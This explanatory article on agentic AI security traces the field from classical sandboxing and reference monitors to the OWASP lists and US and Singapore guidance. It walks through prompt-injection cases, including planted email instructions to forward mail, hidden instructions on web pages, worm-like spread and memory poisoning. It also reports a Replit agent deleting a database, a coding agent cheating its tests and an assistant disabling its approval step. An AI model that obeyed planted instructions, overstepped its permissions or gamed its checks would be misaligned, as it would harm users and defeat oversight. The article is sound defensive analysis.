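# Agentic AI security: what it is, how far the sandbox analogy carries, and how it grew out of language-model security

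## AI agents and the sandboxing of untrusted code

Agentic AI security is the branch of computer security concerned with AI systems that can take actions, such as searching a mailbox, running a command, editing a database or submitting a payment. These systems can act because their developers have connected a language model to ordinary software. The goal is to prevent them from causing effects that their owners have prohibited. An attacker can cause such an effect by planting instructions in something the system reads, and a user can cause one by asking for more than they are entitled to. The system's own choices can also cause one, even when nobody intends any harm.

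Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the older problem of running a program that the computer's owner does not trust. The standard answer is a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach, whatever that code tries to do. Sandboxes work well for many programs, and engineers who build agents use them too. It is harder to say whether an agent in a sandbox is as safe as a document viewer in one, and the answer depends on what made the sandbox work for the document viewer.

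### One turn of an agent's loop

The term "agent" long had no agreed definition. The software developer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions on Twitter and had an AI model sort them into 13 groups. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on one sentence: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation of it. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as reading a file or sending an email. In the loop, the result of each tool goes back to the model, which then produces its next output, and the goal provides a stopping point. Willison deliberately left out "set by a user" because in some products one model sets the goal for another.

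The agent runtime, which Willison calls the harness, is conventional software that sits between the model and the tools. It assembles the model's input, executes the tool calls and stores the state. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Willison's definition and presents the loop as an algorithm. For example, an assistant might have access to an employee's work email and the company's expense system. The employee types a request to collect the receipts from last week's trip to Lisbon and file an expense claim.

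The runtime first builds a system prompt, p_s = f(I, M, T, S, C), from a description of the assistant's identity and manner (I), any stored memory relevant to the request (M, perhaps the employee's cost centre), the list of available tools (T), descriptions of any skills (S), and the session history (C). Skills are written guides to particular kinds of task. The employee's request becomes the user prompt, p_u, and the model receives only the message list [p_s, p_u].

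Next the runtime passes the list to the model, which returns text, in this case a structured request to call the email search tool with the arguments "receipt", "Lisbon" and last week's dates. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. The runtime appends the model's output to the list, recognises it as a tool call, and runs the search with the employee's credentials. It then completes the turn by appending the result, say four emails from an airline, a hotel, a taxi firm and a restaurant.

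On the next turn the model receives the whole list again, with the latest request and result added, and might ask to open the hotel's email. Over further turns the agent reads the other receipts, fills in the form and submits it. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. The employee then gets a short message saying that the claim has been submitted. The list may hold card numbers, home addresses and much of the employee's inbox, and Pirch and colleagues point out that this gap between the internal record and the visible reply matters for security.

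The model only produces text, while the runtime holds the credentials and does what the text requests, so anyone who can influence the text can influence what happens to the mailbox. Developers usually put some rules in the system prompt, such as not writing to anyone outside the company, but these are entries in the same list as everything else the model reads. Pirch and colleagues observe that only the model applies these rules, so text that arrives later can override them.

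### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the four emails comes from a stranger instead of the hotel. It looks like an invoice but includes a passage telling any AI assistant that processes the mailbox to forward the employee's recent correspondence to an outside address. The runtime appends this email to the message list like any other. If the model then requests to forward the mail, and nothing in the runtime stops it, the correspondence leaves the company under the employee's name. The stranger can do this with only the employee's address, without a password or a flaw in the mail software.

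Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads while working, as here, and direct when the attacker types it into the conversation. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because most of their work is reading other people's content.

The weakness is that the system prompt, the employee's request and the stranger's email all reach the language model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words on which it computes. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Labels in the text can mark where the email begins and ends, and training can make a model more likely to follow them, but this is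 still a learned tendency, and a persistent attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

Mixing instructions with data has long caused trouble in computing. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces one root of software vulnerabilities to the von Neumann architecture, in which a computer keeps programs and data in the same memory. Processor designers responded with hardware that lets an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so that outside data cannot run as code. Databases have a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the text changes what the command does. Programmers prevent this with prepared statements, which send the command and the text separately so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command.

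No comparable fix exists for language models. Current defences include detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise the proper instructions, and marking data as data. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. The agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

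A strict rule that the model must ignore every instruction in its data would not solve the problem, even if it could be enforced. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, gives two reasons. First, useful work often depends on following instructions that the user never typed. An agent learning to use a new programming interface has to follow its documentation, and the expense assistant may have to follow a note from the finance department about how to itemise hotel bills. Second, hostile data can do damage without containing any instruction. For example, a forged receipt for twice the real amount puts a false figure in the claim.

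Harm can also occur without an attacker. The assistant might submit a claim that the employee wanted only as a draft, or tidy the inbox by deleting the receipts after filing them. The position paper therefore defines the goal as preventing prohibited actions and data flows, whatever their cause, and does not count an action as a violation if the system blocks it before execution. Operating system designers set themselves the same goal half a century ago.

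### Programs nobody trusts

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its existing protection was a barrier around the machine and its authorized users, which could not stop one of those users from writing hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's recommendations for dealing with this "malicious user". Teams of testers had been trying to break into the systems of the day, and according to the panel every known attempt had succeeded. A failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

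The panel proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table M with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). When subject s requests access of type r to object o, the monitor allows it only if r appears in the cell M[s, o]. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The last requirement ruled out treating a whole operating system as the monitor. Anderson gave the example of Honeywell's GCOS III, which had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software.

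Everything that must work correctly for the check to be reliable later became known as the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the reference monitor and the security policy (the explicit rules for permitted actions and data flows) in this base, but not the model. Designers try to keep the base small because a mistake in it can undo the protection of everything else, whereas a mistake in an untrusted component may ruin that component's work.

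A reference monitor controls what a program can access. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers what the program does with the data it gets. In the paper, a customer gives confidential data to a service written by somebody else. If the service does the job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but if it secretly passes the data to the service's owner, there will generally be no sign of it. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it cannot leak data in this way.

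Lampson listed ways a service could leak data to its owner. It could keep the data and return it when the owner next called the service, write it to a file in the owner's directory, put it in a temporary file that the owner can read, or send a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill. It could open and close files in a pattern that another program could detect by checking whether they were locked. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that a program running alongside could read the message from changes in the system's performance. Some of these routes use storage, and some, like the bill, are legitimate outputs that carry extra information. Lampson called the last route a covert channel, meaning a path that nobody intended for communication.

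Total isolation would close every path for leaks, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because a program that can't call any other program can do very little. Under weaker, workable rules, a confined program must keep no memory between calls, any untrusted program it calls must also be confined, and the customer must determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, one can instead limit how much information it carries. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite but doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

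Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, drew eight design principles from the experience of this period, because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, to limit the damage from accidents and attacks. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system denies access unless someone has expressly allowed it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years.

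The less famous principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and depend on, because information could pass between users through any of them. The remaining four principles are to keep designs simple, avoid relying on their secrecy, require two keys instead of one where feasible, and make controls easy to use correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight as warnings, meaning that a violation was a sign of possible trouble and a reason to re-examine the design.

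*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how a system can follow its access rules and still do the wrong thing. It tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory, and the operators had given it permission to write to files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and debugging output replaced the billing records.

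Neither program had malfunctioned, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and no way to indicate which one a given request relied on. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, a term that now covers any program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

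The expense assistant closely resembles the compiler, since it acts with the employee's authority on text that comes partly from strangers. The NCSC recommends thinking of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than as another form of code injection. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to the assistant, because a capability helps only if the program can track who made each request, and a language model receives all of its sources in one stream.

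### A file conversion in Janus

By the mid-1990s the untrusted program was often one that people had installed themselves. Web browsers passed downloaded documents to helper applications, such as video players and viewers for PostScript, a document format for printing. These were large programs with known security holes, and the documents could come from anyone. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) presented Janus, a sandbox for these applications. Janus intercepted system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to do anything beyond computing in its own memory, such as opening a file, starting another program or using the network.

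Someone might use Janus to run a program that converts a downloaded PostScript document into an image. Janus first reads its security policy from a configuration file. A line such as `path allow read,write /tmp/*` lets the program read and write files in the temporary directory. Janus then cleans up the program's environment, limits its memory, puts it in its own directory and starts it.

The converter's first important request is to open the downloaded document. The operating system puts the converter to sleep and wakes Janus, a separate process whose memory the converter cannot access. Janus runs the policy modules for that type of request, and each returns "allow", "deny" or "no comment". The last "allow" or "deny" applies, unless the request is covered by one of the few rules that an administrator has marked as final. The document is in the permitted directory, so Janus allows the request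 and wakes the converter. Janus allows the request to create the output image in the same way.

Now suppose the document is malicious and exploits a bug in the converter to take control of it. The converter then tries to write to `.rhosts`, a file in the user's home directory that determines who may log in from other machines without a password. As before, the converter sleeps, and Janus wakes and checks the modules. None of them allows the request, and Janus denies anything that isn't explicitly allowed. It wakes the converter with an instruction to abort the call, and the converter receives an error code instead of an open file. If the converter makes the identical request 100 times in a row, Janus treats it as stuck and kills it.

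Classical sandboxes are already designed to contain hostile code. The Berkeley team behind Janus assumed that an outsider might control the helper application completely, and aimed only to confine the damage to the application's window, temporary files and other short-lived objects. Janus therefore did not have to detect that the document was malicious or that the converter had been compromised. Anderson's panel likewise planned for a hostile user, and Lampson for a service that tries to leak. An agent that an attacker has taken over, or that pursues some harmful aim of its own, fits this tradition in that respect.

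Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, compared with more than 60,000 for the PostScript interpreter Ghostscript. The team played nine films and displayed seven PostScript documents, each 50 times inside the sandbox and 50 times outside, and found no significant slowdown. Part of the reason was that Janus checked every request to open a file but did not check the later reads and writes, since a program can write only to a file it has already opened.

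Janus filtered the requests of a program running directly on the host's operating system. Present-day sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host the confined program can touch. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, limits to a private set of files, processes and network connections. The same kernel serves everything else on the machine, so a flaw in it can let the program escape. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an extra program that receives the confined program's system calls and handles most of them itself, which leaves far fewer direct routes to the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and an attacker has to break the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation, to escape. Anderson considered this arrangement in 1972, with IBM's VM/370 as an example. The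 choice among the three affects how hard it is to break out, but not what a program can do with the access its policy grants. An assistant that can send the employee's mail can send it to the wrong person from inside a virtual machine as easily as from a container.

### Five conditions for a useful guarantee

The converter was a good candidate for a sandbox. Its example and the older papers suggest five conditions under which a sandbox's guarantee is worth having. If one of these conditions isn't met, a sandbox can still limit damage, but its guarantee is weaker than it was for the converter.

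1. Someone can state the program's needs before it runs. The converter needs one document, one output file, some shared libraries and perhaps a window. Goldberg and colleagues called it an inherent limitation of Janus that it suits only programs which do not legitimately need many privileges, and they expected trouble with web browsers, chiefly because browsers need such broad access to the network. Phones meet the condition by another route. On Android, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it, the makers of the operating system define a set of permissions and an app's developer selects from them, which is feasible because an app generally performs a fixed set of tasks. An agent gets its task from the user in plain language, and the task can change along the way. Today's expense claim requires email and a form. Tomorrow's may require the calendar and a site with exchange rates,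 and nobody wrote that down when they installed the assistant.

2. The system can tell instructions from data. Memory that is writable or executable but never both helps to keep a program the same program while it handles hostile input. The protection is imperfect, since attackers learned to assemble new behaviour out of code that was already there, but it is a firm rule that hardware enforces. Language models have no such rule, as the NCSC stresses. Janus shows that a sandbox can sometimes do without one. PostScript is a full programming language, so every PostScript document is in a sense a set of instructions, and Janus held the converter to its policy all the same. It could do so because the policy gave the converter so little. The more a program is allowed to do, the more depends on who is instructing it.

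3. Every effect passes a check. This is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, and Saltzer and Schroeder called the same principle, applied systematically, the primary underpinning of a protection system. They added that it takes a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. For Janus it meant following every child process that the converter started, because an unwatched child could have done what its parent could not. It also ruled out the easier method of replacing the dangerous library functions with safe versions, since a hostile program can skip the library and make the system call directly. An agent's effects are more scattered. Some are files on the local machine, while others take place on a mail server or in an accounting system that the sandbox does not contain. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows for several checkpoints, such as a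 gateway in front of the tools and a proxy for egress control (limits on the network destinations that a confined system can contact), provided that together they catch every security-relevant action before it happens and leave no way round.

4. Misuse of a permitted action does little harm. Janus rests openly on this assumption: an application "can do little harm" if its access to the operating system is suitably restricted. At worst a hijacked converter produces a bad image and wrecks its own temporary files. Even there, one permission was more dangerous than it looked. Any program allowed to draw a window on the X display system of the time had full access to every other program's windows, so the team had to put a filtering proxy in between. Hardy's compiler is the case where the assumption failed outright, because a write that the rules allowed destroyed the billing records. With the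 expense assistant the trouble is closer to the surface. Sending email and submitting claims for money are the actions the employee wants from it, and they are also the ones an attacker would choose.

5. Separate runs stay separate. Lampson began from the rule that a confined program must carry nothing over from one call to the next, and the principle of least common mechanism warns about anything that several users share. Janus by default gave each run a new directory with a random name, and let a confined program send signals only to itself and its children. The expense assistant breaks Lampson's rule by design. It remembers the employee's cost centre, and it works in a mailbox where anything that one session leaves behind is there for the next session to read. Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that they call AgentSandbox. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct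 contact with outside services. For each task the system creates a fresh agent, gives it only the data that the task requires, and discards it at the end, so that an injected instruction should expire along with the agent that read it.

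## From language-model applications to agents: the OWASP lists and government definitions

In 2022 most products built on language models only returned text. The program added the user's input to a fixed prompt written by the developer, such as an instruction to translate into French, and the user read the reply. That September the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that input containing its own instruction could make OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the developer's task. Willison named the problem prompt injection the same month, by analogy with SQL injection. Twitter users used it to make a remote-work company's automated account post absurd statements. This did little beyond embarrassing the company, because the software could only post replies.

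In these cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*. Language models had begun to read web pages, emails and documents for their users, which made possible what the team called indirect prompt injection. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and their own test applications, which could search the web, fetch pages, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes between sessions.

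Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser. When that page contained hidden instructions, the chatbot tried to get the user's name in conversation and send it to the attacker through a link. In the test applications, an email assistant that read a poisoned message sent it on to the user's contacts, so the attack spread like a computer worm. Another application saved the attacker's instructions in its notes and retrieved them in a later session. The team wanted to show that such attacks were possible and did not measure how often they worked. The test applications already had most of what people now mean by an agent, including tools, stored memory and the user's authority to send mail.

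### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation best known for ranking the ten most serious risks to web applications. In August 2023 it published a similar Top 10 for LLM applications, with prompt injection in first place. Training data poisoning, supply chain vulnerabilities and model theft concerned the model and where it came from. Other entries covered leaks of sensitive information, resource-heavy requests that overload the system, programs that pass a model's output to a browser or database without checking it, and people trusting wrong answers ("overreliance"). Only the seventh and eighth entries, insecure plugin design and excessive agency, were mainly about models that could take actions.

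OWASP's *LLM08*, the eighth entry in its list, defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected or ambiguous output from a model lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. The cause could be a prompt injection, a malicious plugin, a harmless but badly written prompt, or a poor model. The next edition's version, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, added "manipulated" outputs to the definition and still covers malfunctions from any cause.

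OWASP gives three root causes, and the expense assistant could have all of them. It has excessive functionality if its email tool can delete messages when the job only requires reading them. It has excessive permissions if its credentials open every mailbox in the company, and excessive autonomy if it submits a claim for money without asking the employee first. The people who connected the model to the company's software made all of these choices. A better model would produce bad outputs less often, but a bad output could still do as much harm.

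OWASP built on this entry in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025. Introducing the list on behalf of the team, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project "had already talked about excessive agency" but needed to go deeper into agents. The entry also rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of the older list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

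### The two lists side by side

Practitioners' judgement alone determined the earlier rankings. For the 2026 edition, according to the software security company ReversingLabs, OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its classifiers found that 6,639 of these records had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the total and the incident data for one quarter.

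Excessive agency ranked near the top in both the vote and the incident data. Prompt injection ranked first on the final list but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice injections, or noticed and had no reason to report them. Prompt injection's first place is therefore better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often it does damage.

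The table gives the 2026 order as SC Media published it. The last column lists the agentic entries with the most similar descriptions, using OWASP's numbering (ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative).

| 2026 rank | LLM application risk | 2025 rank | Closest agentic entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | ASI01 Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | None of its own |
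| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | ASI02 Tool misuse; ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse; ASI10 Rogue agents |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | None of its own |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | ASI08 Cascading failures; ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | None of its own |
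| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | ASI05 Unexpected code execution |
| – | No counterpart | – | ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication |

Of the risks in LLM applications, supply chain risk changes least when applied to agents. Every LLM application depends on models, data and code from other people. An agent may also load components while running, through standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. A software review done before release will not cover tools that the agent connects to afterwards.

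Agents can also leak data. An LLM application typically does so by showing information to the wrong person, whereas an agent can also send it. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore prepared with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a personnel chatbot that reads the company wiki. An attacker plants an instruction on a page about setting up laptops. Later, an employee asks how to see a payslip, and the bot reads the page and emails the payroll file to an outside address. The firewall raises no alarm because the bot has used a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

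In 2026, OWASP widened "system prompt leakage" into "hidden context exposure". The broader category suits agents because their message lists hold stored memories and tool results as well as the developer's instructions.

Other risks change once the model can act. Prompt injection spoils a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can replace the goal that guides all the later steps, which is why it appears on the agentic list as goal hijack. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a hostile email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose company data.

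Improper output handling used to mean that a developer had carelessly passed a model's text to another program. An agent's runtime routinely passes text to other programs, because that is how it calls tools. The corresponding agentic risk is that the text ends up running as code on the machine. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth on OWASP's LLM list in 2026, even though OWASP widened the entry's scope. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that everything above it had become more urgent.

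Poisoning has moved from training to use. To poison training data, an attacker has to get at it before the developer trains the model, and the effect reaches everyone who uses that model. To poison an agent's memory, one successful injection into one running agent may be enough. The security company Invicti points out that an injection written to persistent memory does not expire with the session and taints every later interaction that reads it. The same is true of a document store that a model searches for background material, which is where the "vector and embedding" entry applies. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and make such searches possible.)

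Misinformation rose two places. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the opposite of the pattern for prompt injection. In 2023 the worry was that a person would believe a wrong answer. An agent can put a wrong answer straight into its next tool call or send it to another agent without any person believing it first. The agentic list calls this cascading failure. Where a person still approves the actions, a related entry covers confident, polished explanations that persuade the approver to allow something harmful.

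The security company Mend.io goes further in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* and concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The ranking does not establish that, because OWASP based it on the number of incidents, not their cost.

Unbounded consumption rose four places because agents work in loops. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, and that a failed step may repeat many times. The bill is the same whether an attacker started the loop or the agent got stuck in it. Limiting how often people can send chat messages does little to prevent this, so Cohen recommends limiting steps, tool calls and spending for each user and session.

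Identity hardly matters for a program that only answers its user, but the expense assistant needs an account to log in to the mail server and the accounting system. If it uses the employee's credentials, the records on those systems may not show whether the employee or the assistant sent a message, and anyone who steals the credentials can reach everything the credentials give access to. NIST, the US standards agency, is publishing a series on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. The series includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

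Messages between agents are a new category, because a single model inside an application has no other agents to send it false messages. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe forged messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents. The other new category is rogue agents, meaning agents that show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's database.

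The same event could also be classified as excessive agency, and the choice affects how to fix it. Excessive agency is a problem with the permissions someone gave the agent, whereas a rogue agent is a problem with the agent's behavior, and so with its training and supervision.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that none of this is theoretical, but their examples vary in how well they support that claim. The Replit deletion happened to a real user, but security researchers discovered EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it and reported no affected customers. Findings like EchoLeak prove that a product was vulnerable, but not how often the flaw harms anyone.

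According to Mend.io, OWASP's guidance is to use the LLM list when a model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list when the model can act, with tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. The lists overlap, since the LLM list's third entry makes sense only for a model that can act. Mend.io advises ignoring product labels and checking whether each system can call tools, whether it keeps state between sessions, and what it can write to.

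### Harm without an attacker in the government definitions

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools to take "a range of discretionary actions". The scaffolding corresponds to the agent runtime. The request covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. It excludes chatbots and document-search assistants that do not act autonomously, as well as people's use of agents to attack others.

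By this test, the expense assistant is an agent and the Bing Chat of 2023 probably was not, even though Greshake and colleagues had made it try to steal a user's name. The test handles leaks poorly in general. If an assistant requests a web address with confidential data embedded in it, the attacker can get the data without any lasting change to the outside world. This is an instance of Lampson's confinement problem. NIST includes confidentiality among the things at risk, so it presumably meant to cover such leaks, but the wording about persistent changes does not cover them by itself.

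The request sorts the new risks into three kinds. In the first, an attacker supplies hostile data during training or while the model is working, as in indirect prompt injection. In the second, someone has deliberately built a backdoor into the model. In the third, an uncompromised model threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose) or pursuing misaligned objectives. NIST therefore counts harm without an attacker as a security matter if it damages what security has traditionally protected.

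*Securing Agentic AI* gives the same answer. It presents prompt injection and misalignment as two causes of what it calls rogue actions. Misalignment includes cases where an agent misunderstands what the user wants or has acquired undesired goals through imperfect training. The paper's example is a coding agent that cheats to pass its tests when the user wanted working software.

Unlike NIST, the Singapore paper treats agency as a matter of degree, along dimensions such as the complexity of the goal and how independently the system carries it out. This can be useful because many of the government agencies and companies in the paper's survey start an agent in read-only mode and later grant it narrow write permissions, such as opening support tickets. Under NIST's test, such a product might become an agent only when it first receives write permission, even though its model and code have not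 changed.

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the case without an attacker its own name. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the January request used "AI", but its definition of an agent system is almost the same.

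An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one.

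The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the SI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without direction from anyone. A control incident can also fall outside cybersecurity, for instance if an agent moves a physical machine or makes a payment without authorisation.

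If the expense assistant forwards mail because of a stranger's planted instruction, the agencies regard the action as instructed, so they do not count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. If the assistant disables its own approval step to finish the claim sooner without being told to, that is a control incident. The case where the employee wanted only a draft of the claim is harder to classify. The employee did ask for a claim, and whether the agent broke an implicit policy depends on what the employee could reasonably expect it to understand.

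The distinction thus depends on finding out why the agent acted, which *Securing Agentic AI* describes as one of the hard parts of the job. The same input can produce different actions, so investigators may be unable to replay what happened, and they can only partly understand the model's reasoning. An organisation may have to stop an agent long before it knows what kind of incident it is dealing with.

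Many of the preparations NIST, NSA and CISA recommend do not depend on the cause of an incident. They include least privilege, single-use computing infrastructure, a strict list of permitted network destinations, and a monitored gateway for any remaining traffic. The cause matters more afterwards. Investigators look for the hostile content after an injection, but after a control incident they have reason to doubt the model or the instructions it received.

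NIST has continued its work on attackers separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a draft taxonomy issued for public comment in November 2026, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and includes a new index for them. The stranger's email fits easily into this taxonomy, but it is less clear where the assistant that disables its approval step belongs.

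### Models, applications and agents compared

Adversarial machine learning, the subject of that taxonomy, is older than LLM applications. Researchers in the field study attacks on models themselves, such as corrupting training data, crafting inputs that a model misclassifies, and extracting private information from a model. The field can represent model security in a comparison with the two later fields.

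| | Model security | LLM application security | Agent security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The model's weights, its training data and the reliability of its outputs | The application's users, their data and the programs that receive the model's text | Everything the agent can reach with its tools and credentials, plus its memory |
| What counts as failure | The model misclassifies an input, reveals training data or carries a backdoor | The application shows false or confidential text, passes unsafe output to another program or runs up a large bill | A prohibited action or data flow takes effect, even if the agent used valid credentials |
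| Who can cause it | Suppliers of data or models, and people who can query the model | The same people, plus users of the application and writers of content it reads | All of these, plus tool suppliers, other agents, and the agent itself through error or misalignment |
| Main defences | Checks on where data came from, access controls on weights, training against known attacks | Input filters, checks on output before another program uses it, limits on requests | Least privilege for each task, checks on tool calls, sandboxes, egress control, human approval, monitoring and rollback |

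The defences accumulate from left to right, because an agent contains an application and the application contains a model. A company that deploys an agent often controls only the defences in the last column. *Securing Agentic AI* describes a typical arrangement in which one firm trains the model, a second supplies the tools for building agents, and a third decides what data and privileges the agent gets, so no single firm can guarantee the security of the whole system.

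The paper lists the duties that agents add for each party. In-house developers have to set limits on the agent's actions, impose timeouts and network restrictions, and trace where untrusted data goes. End users have to review the agent's approval requests carefully, which they rarely need to do with a chatbot.

### A new discipline or a branch of computer security

People in the field disagree about how much of this is new. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that once AI began taking actions, "the nature of security changed forever". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls traditional security obsolete, on the grounds that agents combine probabilistic reasoning with untrusted inputs in ways older security models did not account for.

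This overstates how much is new. Anderson's panel planned for hostile users in 1972, Janus ran programs on hostile documents, and Hardy had already described a program that misused legitimate authority on a stranger's behalf. The probabilistic part is more plausibly new. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, told ReversingLabs that in the list's first year prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid by taking care. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

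Others agree that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour but draw the opposite conclusion. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the identity software company FusionAuth, argues that permissions determine what a fooled model may do, and that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. Hayes would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on credentials that give little access, expire quickly and are easy to revoke. Mend.io likewise says that application security teams have had least privilege, spending limits and human approval for twenty years. In its view, the unfamiliar problem is that few large companies know which of their AI components can act and what those components can access.

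Both companies sell products that fit this view, though the argument does not depend on that. The argument is essentially the case for a reference monitor, which works well against an agent that tries to reach something outside its job. A monitor does less to prevent harm an agent causes while doing its job, since an expense assistant confined to one mailbox can still send the wrong email from it.

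Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, rejects the emphasis on controls. A team can review and sign off traditional software because it is fixed, but an agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. Maccherone expects agent security to come to resemble site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running by detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. He argues that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", aimed at the right thing, because an agent with too little freedom could not repair its own weaknesses.

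Maccherone is right that nobody can review an agent's behaviour the way they review a program's code, but a sandbox doesn't require such a review. Janus checked each of the document converter's requests as it came, without predicting what the converter would do. The proposal to learn from failures also assumes that an organisation can tolerate the first one, which may be true of a badly sorted inbox but not of a payroll file that has left the company. Such feedback could usefully supplement limits on what an agent can reach, but replacing those limits with it would be risky.

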